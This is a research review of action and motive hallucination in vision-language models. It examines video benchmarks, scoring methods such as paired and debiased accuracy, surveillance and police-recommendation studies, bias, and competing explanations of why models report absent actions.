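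Part of the reason is that the correct answer to all of these yes-or-no questions is no, so a model that tends to say no has an advantage. Still, a clip that misled a model in one format was more likely to mislead it in the other (the average within-model correlation was 0.388), so some of the error seems to come from the clips themselves.

The format also matters for the comparison with people. Abdullah and colleagues had 36 people watch clips without the action and judge whether it was absent, and they were right 86.6 percent of the time. Their task was much closer to the yes-or-no questions than to choosing among 11 descriptions. People scored 35 points higher than the best model did on multiple choice, but only seven points higher than Oryx-7B did on the yes-or-no questions. Neither the human score nor Oryx-7B's has a counterpart for clips that show the action, so Oryx-7B may simply answer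 no often.

### A causal graph in the prompt

Abdullah and colleagues tried to improve action denial with a long prompt called CausalAct. It describes in ordinary words a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects. The graph has seven parts: people, objects, location, their spatial relation, interaction, motion and action. People and objects make an interaction possible, the interaction produces motion, and the interaction and motion determine the action. No arrow leads directly from an object or location to an action.

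A model following the graph would check whether the person's hands are on the keys and whether the fingers are moving before answering "playing the piano". The prompt gives two worked examples, one of a person playing a guitar and one of the same person sitting beside a guitar that leans against the wall. It tells the model to go through the steps without writing them down and to reply only with an option number.

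The prompt helped Ovis2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, but VideoLLaMA3 often failed to follow it and sometimes did worse. With the prompt, Ovis2.5-9B denied absent actions about as well as it did with written reasoning (40.4 percent), and the full test took 109 minutes instead of 639. The researchers also tried Ovis2.5-9B on ordinary action videos, replacing the correct option with "None".

| Collection | Without the graph | With the graph |
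|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 78.7% | 86.1% |
| Kinetics-400 | 80.4% | 91.9% |
| HMDB-51 | 51.2% | 74.3% |
| Something-Something V2 | 16.0% | 37.4% |
| Diving48 | 48.2% | 70.9% |
| FineGym99 | 71.6% | 87.4% |

These gains are substantial for a change of prompt, but the graph itself may not produce them. When the researchers shuffled the arrows or removed some of the parts, the results changed little. The prompt also includes repeated reminders that there may be no interaction or no relevant action, which could be enough to make a model choose "None" more often. A short prompt containing only the reminder would be a good comparison. All the published gains are for videos where "None" is correct, so they don't show whether the prompt also makes models miss actions that do take place.

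The researchers also trained three small models to answer questions about the graph, such as whether interaction can lead to motion, without telling them the action's name. Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 19.8 to 40.7 percent, Ovis2.5-2B from 27.0 to 52.3, and VideoLLaMA3-2B from 25.4 to 43.3. After this training, shuffling the arrows did lower accuracy in most cases, so the graph seems to matter more once a model has learned it. However, the training clips all came from the part of the collection without the action, so the models may have become more likely to choose "None".

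### How scoring deals with a yes-bias

Suppose a test has equal numbers of yes-or-no questions about present and absent actions. A model that always answers yes will score 50% if each question is scored separately. UNSCENE instead gives credit only when a model correctly answers both questions in a pair, one about a present action and one about an absent action, so the same model would score zero.

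| How the model answers | Questions scored separately | Questions scored in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 50% | 0% |
| Always no | 50% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 25% |

VideoHallucer, a benchmark of hallucination in video models, also uses pairs, 976 in all, according to *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026).

Paired scoring also helps identify models that are only partly biased toward saying yes. If a model accepts 97 percent of present actions and rejects 30 percent of absent ones, roughly as LLaVA-1.5 did with actions suggested by objects, it scores 63.5 percent when the questions are scored separately. But it can get at most 30 percent of the pairs right, because each pair requires a correct rejection.

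UCF101-AD has a different imbalance, with about five times as many clips without the action as with it. A model that always chose "None" would get 84 percent of all its questions right, although the best model managed only 58.3. Abdullah and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the accuracy on present actions, P, and on absent actions, D:

harmonic mean = 2PD / (P + D)

This score is zero for a model that always chooses "None", because P is then zero. VideoLLaMA3-7B scores 2 × 96.0 × 51.5 / (96.0 + 51.5) = 67.0 percent, the highest of all the models.

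### Asking the same question in two ways

The average that *MoHallBench* reports over its direct and negated questions is known as debiased accuracy. For an absent action, the correct answers to the two forms are no and yes. If a model says yes to a share p of the direct questions about absent actions and to a share q of the negated ones, then

debiased accuracy on absent actions = ½[(1 − p) + q] = 50% + ½(q − p)

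A model that always says yes has p = q and scores exactly 50 percent, so a score far below 50 needs another explanation. The model may have taken the action to be present, but it may also have trouble with negation. If it answers no to every negated question, then q = 0 and every mistaken yes to a direct question pulls its score below 50.

The benchmark's consistency score helps to tell these apart. It is the share of cases in which a model gives opposite answers to the two forms, as it should:

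consistency = (number of cases with opposite answers) / (number of cases)

Consistent answers can be right or wrong. A model either denies the absent action in both forms or affirms it in both. The two shares add up to the consistency score C, and the difference between them is q − p. It follows that

share affirmed in both forms = ½(C + p − q)

share denied in both forms = ½(C + q − p)

The next table applies these formulas to the published figures for actions that objects suggest but that are absent. A model that answered by coin toss would affirm the action in 25 percent of cases, deny it in 25 percent and give contradictory answers in 50 percent.

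| Model | Yes to the direct question | Affirmed in both forms | Denied in both forms | Contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLlama3-7B | 75% | 59% | 16% | 25% |
| InternVL3-8B | 66% | 49% | 23% | 28% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99% | 49% | 1% | 50% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 51% | 48% | 7% | 45% |
| Tarsier2-7B | 42% | 40% | 10% | 51% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46% | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| Perception-LM-8B | 40% | 34% | 31% | 34% |
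| Molmo2-8B | 30% | 29% | 9% | 62% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 90% | 28% | 8% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24% | 24% | 0% | 76% |

VideoLlama3 and InternVL3 are the clearest cases of hallucination, because they usually indicate that the absent action happened however the question is phrased. The low scores of Molmo2, MiniCPM and Qwen2.5-VL come more from difficulty with the negated question. Molmo2 and MiniCPM both have a debiased accuracy of about 40 percent here, but when asked directly, MiniCPM accepts 90 percent of the absent actions and Molmo2 only 30 percent. Answers to the direct question are therefore a better measure than debiased accuracy of how often a model would wrongly confirm an action.

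The benchmark's pair accuracy, which links a clip with the action to a clip without it, can also be written as a formula:

pair accuracy = ½(share of clip pairs correct in the direct form + share correct in the negated form)

In the test of missing endings in sports, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered the direct question correctly for 92.6 percent of the complete clips and 28.0 percent of the shortened ones, so it got both clips right in between 20.6 and 28.0 percent of the pairs. When the question was negated, it got none of the shortened clips right, and therefore none of the pairs. The average for the two forms of the question must then lie between 10.3 and 14.0 percent, which is consistent with the published figure of 11.0 percent.

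### Yes or no, or one of four

Yang, Lei and colleagues (2025) used both yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about television clips in *MESH*. They argue that multiple choice is better because it covers several statements at once and allows a wider range of scores, since guessing earns 25 percent instead of 50. It also helps with ambiguous cases. In one clip, a man picks up his napkin under a table, but the sampled frames could also show someone handing it to him. A yes-or-no question would require the model to judge that statement on its own, whereas a multiple-choice question only requires it to pick the best of four options.

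Their results show that a bias toward answering yes can hide much of a model's ability to recognize objects. Yes is the correct answer to about half of their yes-or-no questions about objects. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, a very small model, answered yes to 99.98 percent of the questions and got 51.2 percent right. When given four options instead, it got 64.9 percent right, so it could recognize many of the objects.

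The format also changed the ranking of three commercial models from 2024 on questions about actions.

| Model | Yes or no | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.3% | 60.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.0% | 75.1% |

The yes-or-no scores are less impressive than they look because the correct answer is no for 15,089 of the 17,577 questions about actions. A model that always answered no would be right 86 percent of the time if every question counted equally.

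The multiple-choice questions have a different limitation because one of the four options is always true. A model can do well by picking the most plausible description, and it never has to reject all four. *MESH* therefore tests whether a model can tell actions apart, but not whether it can answer that nothing happened. The "None" option in UCF101-AD makes that test possible, but it also lowers the scores of models that avoid such options for other reasons.

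### Are the absent actions really absent?

All of these tests depend on establishing that an action did not occur, and some do this more carefully than others. For UCF101-AD, people looked at every clip. *MESH* takes its true actions from existing questions and answers about the television clips, and these cover only some of what happens. Its false descriptions come from other clips, from swapping the characters, or from a language model that rewrites a true action into a similar one.

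Yang and colleagues compared each supposedly false description with the true ones and discarded it if the wording was too similar, to avoid labelling a true description as false. The check doesn't use the video, so if a man sits down but none of the true descriptions mentions it, "a man is sitting down" can pass the check and count as false.

Using language models to write wrong answers is especially risky because they tend to describe what would normally happen, which is often what did happen, so the "wrong" answer may be correct. GPT-4-turbo suggested actions for UNSCENE from only the name of the place, so it could not avoid actions that were visible in the video.

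The human check of UCF101-AD gives a rough upper limit on the share of model errors that mislabelled clips could explain. People disagreed with the labels 13.4 percent of the time. Some of that is surely human error, but if every disagreement were a mislabelled clip that a model had judged correctly, mislabelling would account for about a fifth of VideoLLaMA3-7B's errors on the yes-or-no questions (13.4 out of 63.2) and about two thirds of Oryx-7B's (13.4 out of 20.5). As with the labels for photographs, mislabelling could explain a larger share of the errors when a model makes fewer of them.

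The descriptions in UCF101-AD can also be stricter than the action names. One describes a field hockey penalty that scores, and another describes a volleyball spike that makes the ball hit the ground. If a player takes the penalty and misses, "None" is technically correct, but a model that chooses the penalty has got most of the event right. It is unclear how many clips are like this.

### Judges, frames and human baselines

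Yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers are easy to grade. Free descriptions usually need another language model as a judge, and the result can depend heavily on the judge's instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares judges on text using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the reference labels and 0 for chance-level agreement. On the same answers, GPT-5-mini's kappa was 0.19 with one prompt and 0.63 and 0.65 with two others. With the prompt that scored 0.19, it made 117 false positives and 2 false negatives.

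Papers also use different models as judges. The original EventHallusion paper used GPT-4o to grade descriptions, while *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* uses GPT-5.6 Luna with the same prompt. The change of judge alone may make their scores differ.

The effect of adding frames depends on the question format. On the multiple-choice questions about actions in *MESH*, using 32 frames instead of one raised LLaVA-Video-7B's score from 60.1 to 82.3 percent and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 57.1 to 67.2 percent. One option is always true in these questions, so seeing more of the action helps. When an action is absent, more frames can't show more of it, and Qwen3-VL-8B got markedly worse at rejecting absent actions as the number of frames grew from two to 128. Too few frames therefore can't be the main reason models fail to reject absent actions, although a model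 with very few frames may have to guess.

*MoHallBench* has no human scores, and UCF101-AD has them only for the simpler task. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) notes that some earlier benchmarks with shuffled or reversed videos also lacked human scores. Without a human score for the same questions, it is hard to tell how much of a model's low score comes from ambiguous clips or confusing wording, particularly for the negated questions, which people may find awkward too.

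### The newest models

As of early December 2026, there are no published results for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5 on UCF101-AD, *MoHallBench* or *MESH*. The only commercial model tested on UCF101-AD is GPT-4o mini, from 2024, and *MoHallBench* covers only open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The published figures do not show how well the strongest systems can say that an action did not happen.

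The closest results come from tests of other abilities. *No Place to Hide* (2026) tests hallucination in general using pairs of videos with controlled backgrounds. In its supplementary comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did best overall, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest false positives of the closed models. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) tests models including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash on nearly the opposite skill, guessing from partial evidence. A model could be excellent at this and still report its guesses as things it had seen.

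Qwen2.5-VL improved from 19.8 percent at its smallest size to 45.7 percent at its largest, which gives some reason to expect current systems to do better than those tested. But a stronger model isn't necessarily less biased toward answering yes. In *Not Another Text Benchmark*, Gemini was much better than the other models at predicting what would happen next. Yet in a test that involved identifying a moment of contact, its specificity (the share of negative cases it correctly rejected) was 30 points lower than Qwen2.5-72B's.

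## Motives and intentions read from the surroundings

Descriptions of people often include a purpose as well as an action. If a video shows a man pushing a thin metal strip into the gap beside a car window, a model could describe what he is doing, what he is trying to do, or why he is doing it.

| Claim | What would support it | What the surroundings suggest |
|---|---|---|
| He is pushing a strip into the door | A few clear frames of his hands | People use tools on cars |
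| He is trying to unlock the car | A longer clip in which he also tries the handle | People who do this usually want to get in |
| He is stealing the car | Evidence of who owns it, which a video rarely contains | A dark street suggests a thief, and a supermarket car park at noon suggests an owner who has locked the keys inside |

The theft is the least certain claim because it requires the other two to be true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the man is pushing in a strip with probability 0.95, that he is trying to unlock the car with probability 0.80 if so, and that he is stealing it with probability 0.50 if he is trying to unlock it. The probability that all three claims are true is then 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.38. A viewer can learn a lot from the man's hands about whether he is pushing in a strip, but almost nothing about whether unlocking the car is part of a theft, so a model that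 reports a theft must get most of its confidence from the street, the hour or the man's clothes.

The categories researchers use can hide inferences about motive. In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025), a model must choose one of 14 classes for each clip. The prompt defines burglary as "Unauthorized intrusion to commit theft" and vandalism as deliberate damage, so both labels include a motive. The list has no neutral label for opening a car door with a tool, so a model shown a man doing this has to label him a criminal of some kind or choose "Normal".

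### Tests of intention reading

In *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025) asked four models about 30 photographs, mostly from stock-photo sites. For each photograph, one researcher wrote down the people's intentions, the visual cues that revealed them, and what might happen next. The models described the same three things in their own words, and the researchers scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

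| Model | Intention (of 30) | Visual cues (of 30) | What happens next (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5 | 27 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 17 | 16.5 | 16 |
| LLaVA-7B | 7.5 | 8.5 | 7 |

The smaller models sometimes named the right intention but cited the wrong visual cue. GPT-4o mini, for instance, mistook a purse for a camera and still got the intention right. The totals don't show how often this happened, because they don't link the intention a model named to the cue it cited for the same photograph. Other misread cues led to wrong answers, as when all four models mistook a priest's cassock and stole for graduation robes.

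The test is small, and Wen and colleagues kept only photographs with clear cues. People in stock photographs are usually posing, so the "right" intention is the one the picture was meant to convey.

Gao and colleagues used a larger set, IntentBench, with 100 images of ambiguous social situations. All 37 models scored above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and GPT-4o came close to the human score. The human scores came from 22 students, and the researchers rewrote any question that fewer than 80 percent of the students answered correctly. A high score therefore means that a model agrees with the usual reading of a scene.

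Gao and colleagues also tested whether the models understood other people's minds more generally, by asking what a doll would see from its side of a group of cans. No model did better than chance, and across models, scores on this task were almost unrelated to scores on the intention task (a correlation of 0.03). The researchers take this as a sign that models can recognize intentions, perhaps from learned associations, without working out another person's point of view. But they acknowledge that everyday scenes may be more common in training data than dolls and cans, which could also explain the difference.

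### How much a model can guess without the video

A more direct check is to ask the questions without showing the video. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *IntentQA* with 2,134 five-choice test questions about everyday videos. They chose the questions so that the same action has different purposes in different videos. For example, someone pointing at a cup could be asking for water if they are at a dinner table, or asking someone to wash up if they are beside a full sink.

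| | All questions | Why someone did something | What came before or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, without the video | 54.6% | 55.2% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, with the video | 55.9% | 59.0% | 46.7% |
| Best full system | 64.8% | 69.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 78.5% | 77.8% | 79.1% |

GPT-4 got more than half of the questions right without the video, by judging which answer sounded most plausible, whereas guessing would score 20 percent. Qwen, a vision-language model that was given the video, scored only about one point higher. The best system gave GPT-4 a written description of the video and another model's score for each answer, which added about ten points. A system therefore needs mostly common sense about why people do things to get a respectable score on this test.

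The video helped most with questions about why someone did something, where the best system scored nearly 15 points higher than GPT-4 alone. It gained only 3.5 points on questions about what came before or after an action, where the intention is an unstated link between two events. On those questions, the system scored 28 points below people.

In one published example, the language model gave the right answer but invented evidence for it. The question was why a woman walked back towards a stroller. The video model's top answer was "follow girl in pink", which the language model replaced with the correct answer, "to push stroller". Its explanation was that, according to the written description, the woman had been walking with a child in a stroller. The description mentions a woman, a child, a fence and some cars, but no stroller. The language model probably took the stroller from the question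 and the rest from what people usually do with strollers.

Li and colleagues also made the questions harder by replacing one wrong answer with a near copy of the right one, such as "to drive stroller". The best system's score fell from 64.8 to 59.7 percent, and people's fell from 78.5 to 76.2. However, some of the near copies are not clearly wrong. In one case, a girl puts her hands on the floor before standing up, and the system was marked wrong for choosing "balance herself" over "support herself".

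Newer models also have trouble interpreting what they see. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, tested 27 models on 8,000 questions about movement, viewpoint and purpose in real videos. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 57.3 percent correctly, while 11 people averaged 90.6 percent.

For 200 of the questions, the researchers added an easier one about something a model had to detect first, such as whether an object was present. Six of seven models got 70.5 to 86 percent of these right, 32.5 to 50.5 points better than on the matching harder questions. Most of the models could detect what they needed and still got the harder answer wrong. But the benchmark covers much more than intentions. When Gu and colleagues classified 300 errors, mistakes about where and when things happened were the most common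 kind, at 28.8 percent. Linking an action to the wrong goal was not among the four most common kinds.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports something similar for 24 models on questions about what a scene implies. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, sorted the models' 8,573 wrong answers by cause. It attributed 57 percent of the wrong answers about videos to missing or misreading something the scene only implied. These questions aren't specifically about intentions either.

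There is therefore little direct evidence on invented motives, because these benchmarks mostly test whether a model can identify an intention that people agree is there. A better test would show someone in a setting that suggests an intention they don't have, such as an owner unlocking his own car at night, and would give credit for answering that the video doesn't show why. It would test motives the way the clips of someone standing beside a piano without playing it test actions.

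### When people fail at what they are trying to do

What a person does can also differ from what they intended because something goes wrong. A waiter who drops a tray was trying to carry it, but a model that relies on the restaurant setting may report that he served the food. Grover, Vineet and Rawat (2024), in *Navigating Hallucinations for Reasoning of Unintentional Activities*, tested whether models could explain such failed actions. They used 3,500 YouTube videos of everyday mishaps, with written accounts of what people had meant to do and what went wrong.

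These early models did badly. GPT-3.5 scored how well their explanations matched the written accounts on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best model, Video-ChatGPT, averaged 0.24. It did about as well on 65 surveillance videos of crimes and accidents. Asking it to propose several descriptions, goals and reasons, and to choose among them at each step, raised its score on the mishaps only to 0.28.

Even when a model detected that something had gone wrong, it often gave a generic reason that made little use of the video. Telling Video-ChatGPT the person's goal raised its score on multiple-choice questions from 0.46 to 0.67, which suggests that it had trouble inferring the goal on its own. The wrong options were unrelated to the video, though, so being given the goal may simply have made them easier to rule out.

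### Asking a model whether to call the police

A wrong guess about motives does the most harm when someone uses a model to watch strangers. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) tested three commercial models on 928 videos from Amazon Ring home cameras. Hired annotators had labelled 39.4 percent of the videos as showing a theft or an attempted or actual break-in. The researchers gave the models up to ten frames per video and asked, in separate prompts, whether a crime was happening and whether the police should be called.

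| Model | A crime is happening | Call the police | Call the police, among videos without a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 20% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 46% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | 44% | 43.0% |

The figures for GPT-4 leave out its refusals, which made up 81 percent of its responses to the question about the police. The other two models recommended calling the police for about 40 percent of the videos in which the annotators saw no crime.

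In one of these videos, the annotators saw a person waiting for someone to answer the door. When the question was about a crime, GPT-4 described a person "checking or reading some papers" and answered no. When it was about the police, GPT-4 described someone going through "what looks like someone else's mail", mentioned possible mail theft and answered yes. The frames were the same, so the question probably prompted the suspicion. Both prompts called the subject "an unfamiliar person near someone's home", which may also have made the models more suspicious.

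Jain and colleagues then estimated how much each feature of a video affected the recommendation when the others stayed the same. Night-time raised the share of yes answers by 33 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model. Darkness is weak evidence of what a particular visitor wants, although it also makes a picture harder to read. Gemini treated people who came to the door and left at once much like thieves. Compared with waiting at the door, leaving at once raised its share of yes answers by 32 points and theft raised it by 24.

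Two of the models, GPT-4 and Gemini, also recommended calling the police less often in neighbourhoods with more white residents, although they weren't told where the videos came from. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 would recommend it about 16 percentage points less often in a neighbourhood that was 80 percent white than in one that was 30 percent white, and Gemini about 8 points less often. The models may have used the houses and gardens in view as cues. But without adjustment for other features, all three models had similar false alarm rates in mostly white and mostly non-white neighbourhoods, so this result is less certain than the one for night-time.

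A cautious person might call the police without assuming a crime, so a recommendation to call isn't quite a claim about motive. The annotators' label for breaking into a vehicle also left motive uncertain, because it covered anyone who tried to open a car door, presumably including someone who had mistaken the car for their own.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with current models. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still uses GPT-4's answers about the papers as an example. The nearest successor is *From Weapons to Events* (2026), in which Mustafa and Husain gave four systems 27 public body-camera recordings from British police forces, 118 minutes in all, and had them list events such as handcuffing and the use of a Taser. Another AI model then judged whether the recording supported each event. Its judgments matched those of human annotators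 on 96 of 100 events.

| System | Events without support | Speech assigned to the wrong role, or missed |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own system | 13.6% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% | 47.6% |

The rates of unsupported events include doubtful cases, since ten of the 25 events that the human annotators counted as unsupported were only partly supported or uncertain. The recordings also over-represent serious incidents, and the study didn't test whether the surroundings had prompted the errors.

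The list of events doesn't include motives, but errors about speech can lead to errors about motive, because what people say is often the best evidence of what they intend. If a system assigns an officer's words to the person being arrested, or a bystander's threat to a suspect, the record will give someone a motive they never expressed. Mustafa and Husain recommend that a person check every output against the footage before it goes into a record.

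Some research prompts make such checking harder. One in *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) tells a model to apply its own knowledge of what counts as deviant behaviour and to answer with a single digit, without reasons. A reader can't tell whether a 1 was based on a punch or only on a dark alley. Another prompt in the paper asks for a "clearly visible act" from a list that includes fighting and shooting, which is easier to check.

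### When the surroundings make conduct look harmless

Context can also lead a model to miss a threat. When the Verge reviewer brandished a knife, Gemini described chopping and carving. When she carried a shotgun past a camera, Gemini called it a "garden tool", as 9to5Google noted.

Both results could come from a policy of leaving weapons out of the descriptions or from poor object recognition. Gemini also confuses harmless tools. When the 9to5Google columnist was using a leaf blower, Gemini changed its description partway through and reported a rake. The knife is the better example of an action inferred from context, because the verbs fit the object.

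One of the photographs Wen and colleagues used showed someone cheating in an exam. None of the four models recognized the cheating. They described the person as "focused" or "multitasking", which is what one would expect of most people in an exam room. DeepSeek-7B described a scene of bullying as an "amusing interaction".

In *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models*, Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025) report the same tendency in surveillance, describing models as biased towards normality and often unable to detect crimes. They add a final step that deliberately leans towards a criminal interpretation, which raised the F1 score for detecting abnormal events by 11.8 points on low-resolution footage. This may be worthwhile when a person reviews each alert, but it replaces an expectation of normality with an expectation of crime, and F1 can rise even if false alarms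 become more common.

Both errors occurred in the Ring experiment, where Gemini 1.0 never reported a crime but often recommended calling the police when there was no crime. A reluctance to accuse people, perhaps from safety training, could explain why it never reported crimes, and a preference for caution could explain why it recommended the police. Making a model either more or less suspicious overall would reduce one error but increase the other, unless the model also got better at using what the person does.

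### Appearance as a cue

A person's skin colour and clothes are context cues too, since they are not part of the movement. Their effect is hard to test with real videos because no two people move in exactly the same way. In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) instead used computer-generated people. They rendered 200 movements, ten for each of 20 actions, with seven skin tones and kept everything else the same.

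One study tested action classifiers on rendered human figures and analysed the three that recognized the actions well enough. All three sometimes changed their label when only the figure's skin tone changed. In one example, a classifier correctly labelled a lighter-skinned figure as cartwheeling but labelled the same movement by a darker-skinned figure as capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art. TC-CLIP, the most accurate of the three, changed its labels most often.

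For each pair of skin tones, the researchers calculated a divergence rate:

divergence rate = (number of movements that get different labels) / (number of movements)

Băltărețu and colleagues then tested whether some pairs of skin tones caused more label changes than others. Seven tones make 21 pairs, so at the usual 5 percent threshold about one pair per model would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, almost no differences between pairs remained. The test only compared the pairs with one another, so it doesn't show that skin tone had no effect. But any small edit to an image can change a close decision, and they did not measure how often the labels changed when they altered something irrelevant, such as the colour of a shirt. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the effect is specific to skin.

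These results come from classifiers that name actions, so they are only indirect evidence of how vision-language models infer motives. The evidence from vision-language models themselves is mixed. Jain and colleagues found no model that recommended calling the police more often for people with darker skin. Gemini recommended it about 6 points less often for them, partly because it gave more ambiguous answers about them. Jain and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Fraser and Kiritchenko with AI-generated pictures of crime-related scenes, where captions for pictures of Black men were more likely to mention violence and to include weapons that weren't there.

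## Competing explanations of the error

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for why vision-language models report actions that did not happen. The explanations attribute the error to different causes, so they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Few training examples require the model to get the verb right | More examples of that kind reduce the error |
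| Weak perception | Details of posture and movement never reach the language model | Changing the language model alone can't fix the error |
| Mixing | Information about the place and the movement merges inside the language model | Keeping the two apart reduces the error |
| Language prior | The language model fills in the verb that usually fits | The error persists when the video is blank or unreadable |
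| Miscalibration | The model gives "yes" too high a probability | A stricter threshold for "yes" removes many errors |

Much of the evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal numbers without changing the model. If a probe can predict from those numbers which way an object moved, the numbers contain that information, though the model may not use it. Interventions are better evidence of a cause, because researchers change the internal numbers and check whether the answer changes too.

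### Few verbs in the training data

Wang and colleagues found 4 to 10 times as many nouns as verbs in several datasets commonly used to train these models. Part of this gap is normal in English, where a sentence like "A man holds a cup at a table" has three nouns and one verb. The ratio might explain why models are worse at verbs in general, but not why they accept absent actions so readily. The uneven frequency of verbs explains more, since models tend to accept common verbs and reject rare ones.

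A shortage of examples in which the verb can't be guessed from the surroundings may matter more than the number of verbs in the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Which Way Did It Move?* that at most 0.91 percent of the examples in LLaVA-Video-178K, a large training set for video models, depend on the direction of a movement. A model can therefore learn nearly all of that set without telling left from right.

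They then trained LLaVA-Video-7B on the missing kind of data, using 100,000 synthetic videos of simple moving shapes. Its accuracy on questions about the direction of such shapes rose from 27.6 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, to 99.7 percent. The trained model reached only 61.0 percent on videos of cut-out pictures of real objects moving across real backgrounds. Missing data evidently caused much of this particular failure, but the skill transferred only partly to more complicated scenes. Direction is also simpler to judge than whether someone is drinking from a cup.

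If training data causes the error, models trained on similar data should make similar mistakes. Wang and colleagues took a majority vote of three models that had individually scored between 73 and 81 percent on questions naming an object. The vote scored 76 percent, but it would have scored about 87 percent if the models' errors had been independent. Wrong labels in the test would also make the models appear to make the same mistakes, and HICO's labels are incomplete.

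### Weak perception of movement

In their survey, Huang and colleagues attribute part of the error to vision encoders designed for still images and to the averaging that compresses a video before it reaches the language model, both of which can discard information about movement.

Sethuraman and colleagues found that the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B hardly compares frames. It takes frames in pairs, but its first layer applies almost the same filter to both, which averages them and loses most of the difference. After that, no information passes between patches from different pairs, so only the language model can compare frames over a longer time.

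The researchers also cut pictures into quarters and showed the quarters either together in one frame or one after another in four frames. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76 percent when the quarters were together and 40 percent when they were in sequence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48 and 4 percent. People scored 96 and 84 percent, so most of the difficulty comes from the models rather than the task.

Camera movement is the clearest case of visual information that never reaches the language model. A probe distinguishing four kinds of camera movement was right only 39.3 percent of the time at Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder and 32 to 37 percent at later stages. *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a Qwen2.5-VL encoder, where information about camera movement was most accessible in a fairly early layer and became less accessible in later layers.

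But the moving shapes give the opposite result. Lee and colleagues' probe identified their direction with 99.8 percent accuracy from the encoder's output, and with about 95 percent accuracy at the position in the language model where the answer is produced. Yet this untrained model answered almost at chance. It contained the information but didn't connect it to the right answer.

Both results can be true, because the tasks differ. To tell which way a circle crosses a plain background, it is enough to know where the circle is in each frame, and an encoder for still images records that well. A smaller movement, such as a hand letting go of a parcel, may well get lost. Complicated scenes also seem to weaken the signal. In the model trained on synthetic shapes, the internal component for direction was smaller when the background was real, and restoring it to its usual size raised accuracy by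 up to 15.5 points. (The researchers used the correct answer to choose which component to enlarge, so the gain partly reflects that help.)

Weak perception can't be the whole explanation. Models make the same kind of error with photographs, which contain no movement, and they report skiing on a mountain with nobody on it. If they merely failed to detect the action, their wrong guesses should also be random, but they tend to name the action typical of the setting.

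### Attention to the image

The errors may occur because the models attend to the wrong part of the photograph. HICO-type labels include boxes around the people and objects, so Wang and colleagues could measure how much attention LLaVA-1.5 gave to the relevant area. It gave that area less attention when it answered wrongly, but the difference was not large.

They also measured attention to the whole image. For each attention head (one of the units in a layer that carry out attention separately), they calculated

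share of attention on the image = attention to image tokens / (attention to image tokens + attention to text tokens)

and averaged this over the heads in the last layer. One might expect wrong answers to go with less attention to the image. That was true when the action was present and the model wrongly answered no. When the action was absent and the model wrongly answered yes, it had paid more attention to the image than when it answered correctly. On multiple-choice questions there was no clear difference.

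So attention to the image was associated with answering yes, not with answering correctly. That would make sense if the model mainly picks up the cup from the image, since the cup is there whether or not the action occurs. Simply increasing attention to the image could therefore make false reports more common.

When Wang and colleagues cropped photographs with one small person and object more or less tightly, the model's accuracy and confidence hardly changed. This is further evidence that finding the right place to look was probably not the main difficulty. The attention measurements are only correlations, mostly from one model released in 2023.

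### Place and movement mixed together

Bae and colleagues argue that the error arises when the language model combines its inputs. Even if a video model has separate tokens for appearance and for change over time, attention can mix them. After a few layers, a token meant to represent movement may also carry information about the snow. If snow and skiing usually appeared together in training, nothing in that training would push the model to keep them apart.

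Bae and colleagues add a second cause, the order of the tokens. The usual method of encoding position makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens, and they argue that it favours nearby ones. If 23 movement tokens, which represent change over time, are followed by 256 appearance tokens and then the question, the first word of the question is on average about 129 places from an appearance token and 268 from a movement token. The encoding would therefore favour the scene regardless of what the video shows. Their model keeps the two kinds of token apart and balances the distances, and it does better on UNSCENE.

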